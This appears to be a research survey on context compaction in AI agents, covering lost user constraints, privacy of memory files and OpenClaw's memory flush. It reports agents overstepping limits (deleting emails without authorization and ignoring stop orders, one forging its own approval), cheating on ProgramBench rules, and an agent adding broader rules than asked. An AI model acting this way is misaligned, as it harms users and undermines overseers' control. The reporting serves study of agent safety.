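Researchers could test these predictions by planting personal facts and side constraints in the training histories, training one model with each objective, and counting how many of the planted details appear in each model's summaries.

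### Answers to the five questions

1. Who wrote the record? The user wrote the messages that stay verbatim, and a model on OpenAI's servers produces the encrypted item. Developers could once give the compact endpoint their own instructions, but OpenAI now lists that option as deprecated.

2. Is it about the person or the task? The retained messages contain whatever users have said about themselves. For the encrypted item, OpenAI's documentation doesn't answer the question.

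3. How long does it last? The item has no documented time limit and remains in use for as long as the developer's program keeps sending it back. ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts between conversations, is a separate system.

4. Does it change later answers? Yes, since the model continues from it. But nobody outside OpenAI can trace an answer to a particular detail in the item.

5. Can the person read and erase it? A developer can show users the retained messages, but not the contents of the item. To erase one detail, the developer would have to go back to the original history, remove every mention of it, compact again and delete the old item. A developer who kept only the compacted version would have to discard the whole item, and with it everything else the agent had carried forward.

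## The deleted emails: a user's instruction lost in a summary

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added, "don't action until I tell you to". Yue believed the instruction was lost during compaction, when the agent had to summarize its history because her inbox was so large.

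The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and can use services such as email. Yue's instruction to wait was a side constraint.

### What happened to Yue's inbox

Yue wrote that she had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes her screenshots, which cover three minutes. In them, Yue asks the agent what it is doing, tells it not to do that, and then twice orders it to stop. The agent keeps running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for trashing everything older than February 15 that isn't on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed its processes.

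Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The agent told Yue that it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

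The cause is also less certain than the headlines suggest, because the compaction explanation is Yue's own and she didn't post the summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from OpenClaw's files beforehand, but might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command. The command is the single word "stop", and Yue's messages contained other words.

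Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This doesn't show that the instruction had survived compaction, since her question repeated it. The agent added that it had written "a hard rule" into MEMORY.md, one of OpenClaw's memory files. Yue's instruction had covered one inbox, but the new rule required approval for bulk operations on email, messages, the calendar and "anything external".

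### Recreating the accident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on Yue's account. They built a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total, mostly from the public archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and had tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. The delete tool didn't require approval, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard.

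The user asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". In scripted replies, the user then told it to keep going but never authorized a deletion. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b summarized it using the prompt from Pi, which OpenClaw also used. Wang and colleagues did this 20 times and continued from each summary five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue.", for a total of 100 sessions.

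The agent deleted no emails before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without authorization in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the user's instruction was missing from the summary. In one session, the summary described the request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are rough because each summary was used in five sessions, so the 25 sessions represent only five summaries.

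The comparison of sessions before and after compaction has another weakness because the agent was also further into its task by the time it deleted anything. A second test avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues resumed from the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

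The summaries lost the instruction even though Pi's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences that the user mentioned. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found requests for the user's goals or constraints in 18 of the 29 published compaction prompts it examined.

### How CONPACT measures the loss

Wang and colleagues then built CONPACT, a wider test with 15 side constraints of five types:

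- Action constraints limit what the agent may do, such as drafting emails but leaving the user to send them.
- Information constraints limit what it may disclose or pass on, such as keeping the user's phone number out of files.
- Process constraints govern how it works, such as searching the web before every answer.
- Preference constraints choose between equally valid options, such as metric and imperial units.
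- Output constraints govern the form of the reply, such as bullet points only.

The three settings are chat, tool use and long research tasks. For each one, Wang and colleagues took 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens and inserted each of the 15 constraints in turn, which gave 750 tests per compactor. In the standard version, the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, and began "For the rest of this session", so its intended duration was clear.

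Retention is the share of constraints that remain in the compacted history as instructions, even if paraphrased. GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was retained, and a human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them. Compliance is how often a model obeys the constraint after compaction. Wang and colleagues measured it with two-option questions. If the user had asked to see messages before the agent sent them, the test might tell the model to email Sarah and have it choose between showing the user a draft and sending the email.

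A model can pick the right option without knowing about the constraint, so CONPACT also corrects for this:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint restated − compliance without the constraint)

For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt in the tool-use setting, this is (60.7 − 46.1) ÷ (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%.

Compaction accounts for only part of the shortfall. Even with the full history, including the constraint, compliance in that setting was only 65.1%, so the model often failed to apply an instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier. The effect of compaction was clearer when the model could write replies and call tools freely. In that test, which used six of the constraints, compliance was 73% with the full history, 32% after compaction and almost 100% when the constraint was restated.

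### What the compactors kept

The table gives the percentage of constraints that survived one compaction. Gemma and Qwen3 used Anthropic's default prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories of 220,000 tokens.

| Compactor | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less informative tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
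| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 0.0 | 36.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 |

The paper's headline retention figure of 17% is the mean of all these results. It describes none of the set-ups well, because GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50% and the other six about 6%. The chat results may be unusually low because Wang and colleagues made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations.

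*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares CONPACT with research on clearing old tool results and suggests that constraints are lost because the history is rewritten, not because it is shortened. The methods in the top two rows of the table don't fit that explanation, since both lost almost everything without writing a summary. Clearing tool results may be safer simply because it leaves the user's messages alone.

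Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, which are requests for changes to software. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them, but this test didn't include GPT-5.4-mini. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than in the main test, because the coding agent sometimes repeated a constraint.

Three features of the history made a large difference:

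- **Length.** In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew. The summaries barely grew with them. Those from gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt averaged 533 tokens for the short histories and 631 for the 100,000-token ones.
- **Position.** The same model and prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because later constraints are closer to the request for a summary. When they halved the history, retention rose to 59% for the first message but hardly changed for the last.
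- **Repetition.** Retention rose quickly as the user repeated the constraint up to ten times, and levelled off by about 30.

Calling the constraint important helped too, but it didn't make any compactor reliable. A user's opening instructions are therefore most at risk of being lost, especially if the user states them once and assumes the agent will remember.

### How far the results reach

CONPACT tested small or mid-sized models, and its summaries were short. The summaries that Wang and colleagues measured from open-weight models averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens for a 100,000-token history, whereas the summary in Amazon's example of Claude's compaction is 3,500 tokens long. A stronger model with room for a longer summary should keep more of the history.

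There is some evidence that it does. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code and found that one compaction kept 81% of the users' constraints. But it lost about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone, compared with 6% of requirements for the software itself. "Don't act until I tell you to" belongs with the instructions that fared badly. (The next section covers losses over many compactions.)

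A summary can also keep an instruction but change its meaning. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a user asked the agent to copy the previous day's habit log but said they had not meditated today. GPT-5.6 Luna's summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no", and failed the task in two of three runs.

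### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues first added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. In the chat setting, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

Their main proposal is to keep the user's lasting constraints in a separate list instead of relying on the summarizer to preserve them. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the user has stated a new one. Its input is the message, the assistant's previous reply (to make sense of phrases like "do that going forward") and the current list. If it finds a new constraint, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, with a short quotation as evidence. At each compaction, the software puts the list after the summary, so no later summary can paraphrase it or leave it out.

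The extractor kept 90.3% of constraints in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

The extractor might still have missed Yue's instruction. It keeps an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after an unrelated question several turns later, and leaves out instructions for the current task. "Don't action until I tell you to" could easily seem to be about the current task. The constraints in the standard test began "For the rest of this session", which makes the decision much easier, and Wang and colleagues don't report trying the extractor on the inbox. Their scores also measure only whether the planted constraints were kept, not whether the extractor wrongly kept passing remarks as lasting rules.

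### When the list becomes a profile

CONPACT suggests that ordinary summaries make poor user profiles. A summary that drops "use metric units" after one compaction is unlikely to describe the user accurately a year later. But CONPACT tested instructions that mostly appeared only once, whereas users are likely to repeat facts about themselves. Users also can't rely on forgetting to protect their privacy, because retention in a single setting ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on the compactor. The summarizing models tended to retain preference constraints best and process constraints worst.

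The extractor reduces the loss by listing what the user wants. It is most reliable for preferences, such as which units to use, and keeps 97.1% of them. It is least reliable for action constraints, keeping 88.2%, and a rule of this kind would have protected Yue's inbox.

The list is meant to shape how the assistant treats the user, so whether it is a user profile depends on what it covers and how long it lasts. "Ask before deleting anything from this inbox" applies to one job and can be dropped when the job ends, while "This user wants to approve every deletion" describes the person and applies to future jobs too. The extractor is designed to select whatever would outlast the current task, so it favours the second kind of entry, which makes the list close to a user profile within a session.

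The extractor usefully leaves out background facts unless they imply a rule for the assistant, but the quotations could weaken this limit. If the grant applicant in the earlier example wrote "one section at a time, because of my migraines", the quotation might include the diagnosis even if the rule didn't.

Discarding the list when a session ends doesn't prevent a lasting profile if the assistant is always on, because it could keep adding to the same list for years. Wang and colleagues say that a constraint applies until the user changes it, withdraws it or its scope ends, but their extractor only adds entries. One of their test constraints tells the assistant not to ask for confirmation before making changes, and another tells it to wait for approval. If a user gave the first in March and the second in June, both would be on the list. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites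 a study in which memories that could only grow did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, so removing old entries can help accuracy as well as privacy.

A better limit would give each entry its own scope and expiry. Yue's instruction could apply to one inbox and lapse when she approved a plan. But software might treat a job as finished too early and cause the same accident again. For many constraints on actions, a simpler solution is to make the tool require approval, in this case the delete tool. The tool then enforces the rule even if the user's instruction is no longer in the model's context. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related safeguard in which the software that checks an agent's permissions reads the user's original messages instead of the summary.

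Preferences are harder to limit this way because they are useful mainly when they carry over to new tasks. A list of preferences kept across tasks is a profile of the user, even if every entry began as an instruction. Ordinary summaries can also become profiles. OpenClaw's current compaction prompt has a section for constraints and rules, and when messages include a sender's ID, it instructs the model to keep each preference linked to the person who expressed it.

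### Answers to the five questions

These answers concern the extractor's list.

1. Who wrote the record? A separate small model did, in its own words, with a short quotation from the user. The user decides what to say but not what counts as a lasting rule.

2. Is it about the person or the task? It contains both, but the test for lasting instructions favours the person.

3. How long does it last? It survives every compaction in the session, and the published design has no step for removing an entry.

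4. Does it change later answers? Yes, and here there is a direct comparison. Adding the list raised compliance by about 40 percentage points in all three settings.

5. Can the person read and erase it? The list is short, plain text, so a developer could easily show it to the user and let them delete entries. Wang and colleagues don't describe such a feature. Deleting an entry would also leave the original message in place, and the extractor could add the rule again if it reread that message. OpenClaw's memory, which a later section covers, has a similar limit: forgetting a derived memory doesn't erase the original conversation, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes.

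## Coding sessions compacted many times: what the summaries keep

Wang and colleagues measured what survives one compaction, but a long coding run can go through dozens. Salle and colleagues studied such runs with stronger models. Most of the agents performed about as well however often they compacted, but their summaries steadily lost the task's rules.

### Scores barely moved

Salle and colleagues ran four models from early 2026 inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, so that the program around the model stayed the same. The tasks came from three benchmarks, and each task could take hours. In PaperBench, the agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small language model.

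The experimenters varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At 380,000, all three averaged two or fewer compactions per run. If compaction harmed the work, scores should have been lower at the lower thresholds.

Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored only 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench at the lowest setting, compared with about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted, so its results are not very informative.

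Salle and colleagues also compared five methods at the 160,000-token setting:

- plain self-summarization
- self-summarization plus clearing old tool results
- self-summarization plus saving the full history to a file that the agent could reopen
- removing older reasoning before summarizing
- having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary

None of the alternatives consistently beat plain self-summarization. Saving the full history should in principle have made compaction lossless, but GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Using summaries written by Haiku made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43, so a method that works for one model may fail with another.

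The experiment used only three papers and two programs, with two runs for each task and setting. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. A modest effect could have gone unnoticed, particularly on PostTrainBench, where results varied widely.

Still, the pattern makes sense for this kind of work, because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is in files that it can reopen after compaction. Summaries also seem good at keeping intermediate results. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that most models kept 92–100% of the values they had computed after each rewrite of their working memory. The extra writing raised the cost of a run by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

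### Three rules that disappeared

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message. In this set-up the summary replaced that message, so the rules stayed in the context only if the summary repeated them. (Some systems avoid the problem. Jiang and colleagues, whose training method an earlier section described, keep the original task prompt beside the summary.)

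On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The summarizing prompt had explicitly asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
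| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 5 labelled which rules each summary contained. A human labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing Sonnet's labels, and the two sets mostly matched. Where they differed, Sonnet had usually marked a rule as present that the human marked as missing, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than measured.

The evidence that agents break rules because their summaries omit them is weak. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it broke a rule before the first compaction, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps, so a lossy summary can't have caused those violations. The two GPT models mostly cheated after compaction, but their summaries omitted most rules nearly every time, so the timing alone doesn't show that the omission led to the cheating.

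Salle and colleagues then excluded the runs that had cheated before their first compaction. For each rule at each compaction in the remaining runs, they checked whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. Agents broke it in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary omitted the rule (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 where the summary kept it (0.3%). With so few violations, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the recreated inbox accident, by contrast, the agent deleted emails far more often when the instruction was missing. This may be because that agent had a delete tool and an apparent request to use it, whereas most ProgramBench agents could simply carry on coding.

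### Why later summaries lose less

The first section estimated how long a detail would last by assuming that it had the same chance of surviving every rewriting. The ProgramBench results don't fit that assumption. If 0.92 of three rules are missing from the first summary, then

(3 − 0.92) ÷ 3 = 69% survive.

With the same loss each time, 0.69¹⁰, or about 3%, would survive ten summaries. The actual figure is 36%.

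| Summary | Rules surviving | Expected if every summary lost 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 12% | 0.002% |

Between the first summary and the tenth, the average loss works out at about 7% per summary, compared with 31% at the first. (Few runs reached 30 compactions, so the last row is rough.)

Differences between models could produce much of this slowdown. Suppose half the runs use a model that keeps 95% of the rules at every summary and half use one that keeps 43%. On average, the runs have 69% of their rules after the first summary. After ten, runs with the first model still have 60% and runs with the second have almost none, for an average of 30%. The average rate of loss slows even though neither model improves, because almost all the remaining rules are in the first model's runs, which lose only 5% at each summary.

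The later figures also come from a different mix of runs, since only some runs last for ten compactions. This probably makes those figures worse, because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped more rules. Within a fixed set of runs, the loss might slow even more than the figures show.

A third possibility is that a model tends to copy forward whatever is already in its summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* tracked individual entries under the headings for decisions and open tasks in OpenClaw's summaries. Of the entries that had a source in the agent's tool results or the previous summary, 22.6% were still there one summary later, 14.4% after two, 10.1% after three and 6.6% after four. Fewer than one in four entries therefore survived the first rewrite, but about two-thirds of those remaining survived each later one.

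These entries were not user rules, and heavily reworded entries count as lost. The figures also can't show whether being copied once makes an entry more likely to be kept again. Some entries may be more useful from the start, and the first rewriting may just remove the less useful ones.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) avoided the problem of runs dropping out by repeatedly compacting each of 20 sets of instructions for coding agents, halving the text every time. According to *The Compaction Cliff* (2026), a blog post about the paper, standard compaction lost nearly half of the safety-critical constraints in the first round and had 10% left after five. Losing half each time would have left about 3%, so the loss slowed here too, though less dramatically.

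Later summaries can lose more than the first. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 unusual project constraints into a simulated 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the default three. After one compaction 91% of the constraints remained, after two 62%, and after three 46%. Losing 9% each time would have left 75%. The later rounds lost more even though they compressed the text less. The first cut the conversation to a ninth of its length, while each later one only about halved what was left. Perhaps the first summary could remove padding, which left later ones with little to cut except the constraints. A single survival rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how long a detail will last, because the rate depends on the model and on what earlier summaries removed.

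What a summary keeps also depends partly on chance. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, gave four open models the same history ten times with the same prompt and got a different summary each time. The summaries became less alike as the history grew. The models were relatively small, and newer ones may be more consistent. If summaries do copy material forward from earlier ones, a chance choice in the first could determine what an agent knows about someone many summaries later.

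### What real users lost

Benchmarks usually give an agent its instructions once, but real users add and change instructions as they work, so Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000. The developers chose to have their agents' transcripts recorded in public code repositories, so they are early adopters and may not be typical.

Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary contained them. As the previous section mentioned, 81% survived. A stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the figure at about 75%. The table gives the losses by kind of constraint, with examples:

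| Kind of constraint | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature request | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Working instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Something to leave alone | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

The summaries lost 6 of 96 feature requests (6%) and 14 of 39 working instructions (36%). The groups are small, but the difference in loss rates is large, and both judges found it.

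These sessions used Claude Code, so the difference in constraint survival between them and ProgramBench may be due to Claude Code and its longer prompt as much as to the tasks. The losses also did not clearly lead to more violations. Half of the missing constraints never became relevant again. Among those that did, the agent violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for constraints that the summary had kept, but this difference could be due to chance.

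Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. The agent has to know what to build, but it can keep working without knowing what to leave alone, and might then do the wrong thing. They add that a requested feature leaves traces in the code, which the agent can reread, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the login page" exists only in the conversation.

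The second point is a better explanation of why scores hold up than of what the summaries contain, because the judges counted only what a summary stated or clearly implied. But the two may be connected, because whenever the agent reopens a file, the feature enters the history again and can be included in the next summary even if the previous one omitted it. An instruction that the user gave only once does not re-enter the history this way.

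### What this predicts for personal facts

The study didn't measure personal facts. It counted a statement as a constraint only if the agent could later follow or violate it, so "I'm a nurse and I work nights" would not qualify. The nearest category was "soft preference", which covered wishes about tone or detail, such as concise answers. But the explanation does suggest what would happen to different kinds of personal fact.

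If the user mentions a fact only once and it has no bearing on the work, it will probably disappear from the summaries quickly. For example, a nurse's shifts are irrelevant to a bug, and nothing in the code would remind the agent of them.

A fact that affects every next step will probably survive more compactions than one that doesn't. In the earlier grant application example, the assistant had to know to send one section at a time because of the migraines, so the summaries were more likely to keep mentioning the migraines than the nurse's shifts.

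Facts in the agent's files could last indefinitely, even if the summary omits them. A coding agent's files are mostly code, but a personal assistant works with email, calendars and documents, which are largely about the user and the people they know. If the assistant's summary omits a diagnosis, it can still find it in an appointment letter in the inbox. The omission therefore does little to protect the user's privacy, and rereading the letter could put the diagnosis back into the next summary.

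Losses in coding sessions are therefore weak evidence that a personal assistant would forget its user. Summaries that favor the task drop a coder's working instructions, but they could keep a good deal about a person when the task is to help with that person's life.

### What a summary can guarantee

The experiments measure what particular models kept. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) ask what any method could guarantee in a fixed amount of space, however good the model.

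The theory models compaction as a game. The compaction method receives a history, treated as a set of separate items such as decisions or error messages, and must reduce it to a message of at most *B* bits before the question is revealed. The model then has to answer from that message alone.

The game has two versions. In the selection game, the method can only choose which items to keep, as when a program drops old messages. In the generation game, it can write anything that fits, including a summary.

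The main theorem links the generation game to a standard problem in computer science called one-way communication. Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer from it. The shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a given level is the problem's one-way communication complexity. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that

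minimum size of the compacted context = one-way communication complexity,

for the same questions and the same permitted error. The proof is short because the two set-ups have identical parts. The summarizer does Alice's job, and the model that later reads the summary does Bob's. Any summarizing method is also a way for Alice and Bob to communicate, and the reverse, with the same message length and the same errors. Decades of results about Alice and Bob therefore apply to compaction.

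A written message can take less space than a selection of items kept from the history. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each taking 10 bits to name, and the later question is which of them were in the history. A written message can mark each possible item present or absent with one bit, for a total of 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or drop whole items, and must never make a mistake, needs room for all 1,024 in the worst case, or 10,240 bits.

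Writing doesn't always help much. Suppose an agent records the outside packages that a program depends on, and a user later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary must determine the whole set exactly. For *N* packages out of *U* possible ones, that takes at least

*N* × log₂(*U* ÷ *N*) bits.

Recording which 200 packages were chosen from about a million (2²⁰) takes at least roughly 2,470 bits. A plain list at 20 bits per package takes 4,000 bits, so a summary can save at most about 38% of the list.

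Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service against the theoretical limit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 15,000 web addresses and told it that, after compaction, it would be asked whether particular addresses were in the set. In three runs it wrote summaries of about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, and then got 51%, 54% and 56% of the questions wrong. Guessing would get 50% wrong. A Bloom filter, a data structure for recording which items are in a set, would get about a third wrong at the same size. With all the addresses still in context, the model got 2% wrong.

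The task was deliberately unnatural, and a language model can't easily build a Bloom filter by writing prose. The summaries left out almost everything specific and kept a rough description of the collection, mentioning fake PayPal pages, hockey and topics related to Montreal. They also included a plan to judge each address by whether it looked typical. If a model summarized a long history with a person in the same way, it would lose most of what the person had said and keep a general impression of them, which it might then use to guess the rest.

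The theory covers one compaction and leaves repeated compaction as an open problem. Each further summary can lose more of the original history, and lost information returns only if the user repeats it or the agent looks it up again. An agent could avoid building on old summaries by summarizing the full history each time, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5 this would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes for a history of 800,000 tokens. They assume an unusually long summary of 100,000 tokens. Writing a 3,500-token summary, as in Amazon's example, would take under a minute and cost about 18 cents, though reading the history would still cost $8 without discounts for reused text.

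The limits are severe when someone may ask about anything in a long history, but they matter less for user profiles. If a system only needs the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions about its user, it can store them in 50 bits. A summary can therefore easily hold a description of a user even when it is too small to guarantee a record of what the user said.

### Answers to the five questions

These answers concern the summaries in Salle and colleagues' two sets of coding sessions.

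1. Who wrote the record? Usually the model doing the task, though one of the five methods gave the job to Claude Haiku 4.5.

2. Is it about the person or the task? It is mainly about the task. Instructions on how to work come closest to describing the user, and they were among the most likely to disappear.

3. How long does it last? The summary lasts until the next compaction replaces it. A rule that survived the first summary often survived several more.

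4. Does it change later answers? The agent works from the summary, but the study couldn't show that omitting a rule led to more violations.

5. Can the person read and erase it? The summaries are readable text. Erasing a line from one may achieve little, because the method that saves the full history leaves every message in a file the agent can open. In *SWE-chat*, the transcripts are also in public repositories, where anyone can read what the developers typed.

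## OpenClaw: notes saved to disk before the context is compacted

OpenClaw, the assistant in Yue's email accident, saves notes to disk just before it compacts a conversation, in a step called the memory flush. The compaction summary belongs to one session, but the agent can load or search the notes in later ones. OpenClaw also keeps a file, USER.md, designed as a profile of its owner.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a server they control. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a central program, the gateway, links a language model to tools and to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Slack and iMessage. One agent can therefore receive messages about its owner's work, family and health from several apps.

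### The memory files

OpenClaw stores its memory as plain text files in a folder called the workspace. The table follows OpenClaw's *Memory overview*.

| File | Contents | Who writes it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USER.md | Preferences, communication style, relationships, current projects | The user or the agent | At the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | The agent, a background process or the user | At the start of a session |
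| Daily notes, filed by date | Observations and details of ongoing work | Mostly the agent | Today's and yesterday's load when the user types /new or /reset; the agent can search the rest |
| DREAMS.md | A diary of what the background process did | The background process | It is meant for people to review |

Preferences used to go in MEMORY.md, according to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. OpenClaw now reserves it for facts that don't belong in a profile, though a long-time user's copy may still contain preferences.

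OpenClaw's *USER template*, also from May, is a form headed "About Your Human", with fields for the person's name, pronouns and time zone, followed by questions about what they care about, what annoys them and what makes them laugh. The agent is supposed to fill it in over time. The template adds that "you're learning about a person, not building a dossier", but doesn't explain the difference. A July version of OpenClaw's *User model* gives a more usable rule, to store only details that improve assistance, though for a personal assistant that could still include most of someone's life.

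The limit on the file's size is firmer. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *User model*, USER.md has a budget of 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 words, about three times the length of the 200-word description in the first section.

Entries in OpenClaw's USER.md are supposed to be instructions, such as "Prefer concise progress updates", rather than observations. This could help with privacy, since "Send long documents one section at a time" doesn't reveal the grant applicant's diagnosis. The agent should replace an entry when the preference changes, so the file shouldn't collect contradictory rules as the add-only list in an earlier section could. The July version also dated each entry. OpenClaw has since dropped the dates and now keeps that history in the daily notes, which may still contain the diagnosis.

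### The memory flush, step by step

1. Before calling the model, OpenClaw checks how full the context will be. A flush is due when

   context in use ≥ context window − reserve.

   The default reserve is 20,000 tokens, so with a 200,000-token window the flush comes at 180,000.

2. The software makes a private copy of the conversation and adds an instruction to save lasting memories. Because it works on a copy, the instruction never appears in the user's conversation.

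3. The model that has been talking to the user decides what to save and appends it to that day's note. If it pastes in an old note or a copied paragraph, the software rejects the text and the model can try again with only the new material.

4. The model usually answers with a marker that tells the software to send nothing, so the user sees no sign of the flush.

5. OpenClaw compacts the conversation, keeping roughly the last 20,000 tokens intact by default. It does this even if the flush failed.

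OpenClaw used to subtract a further margin of 4,000 tokens, so older descriptions may put the trigger at 176,000. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings*, that margin no longer lowers the threshold for the required flush. The reserve can't exceed a quarter of the window, so OpenClaw would flush at 24,000 tokens for a model with a 32,000-token window.

The flush may be the last time the model reads some of the conversation in full. If the older history is too long for one summarizing request, OpenClaw gives the summarizer a sample of the newest messages, older user messages, the oldest messages and evenly spaced stretches of the rest. A detail outside the sample reaches later turns only if the flush saved it or the agent looks it up.

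With the default memory plugin, the flush can change only the daily note. In an April copy of OpenClaw's source code (2026), the flush prompt instructs the model to treat MEMORY.md and several other files as read-only, including the one that defines the agent's character. If a user writes their own flush prompt, the code adds these rules back. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), which compared the code of 12 open-source agents and agent components, also found that OpenClaw's flush adds to dated notes and protects the core identity files. The April prompt doesn't name USER.md among the protected files, but the current software protects it too, because the writing tool can only append to the daily note.

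The prompt doesn't define a lasting memory, so the model has to judge what will matter later. Claude's default compaction prompt instead calls for whatever will help finish the task. The grant applicant's half-finished budget is essential to a summary but useless a month later, when the migraines could still affect how the agent should work. Asking for lasting facts favours facts about the person, as it did with the constraint extractor.

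A full context window also triggers the flush, so a smaller window makes the agent save more often. Suppose that after compaction the context holds a 3,000-token summary, 5,000 tokens of instructions and the 20,000 recent tokens that OpenClaw keeps. The room before the next flush is then

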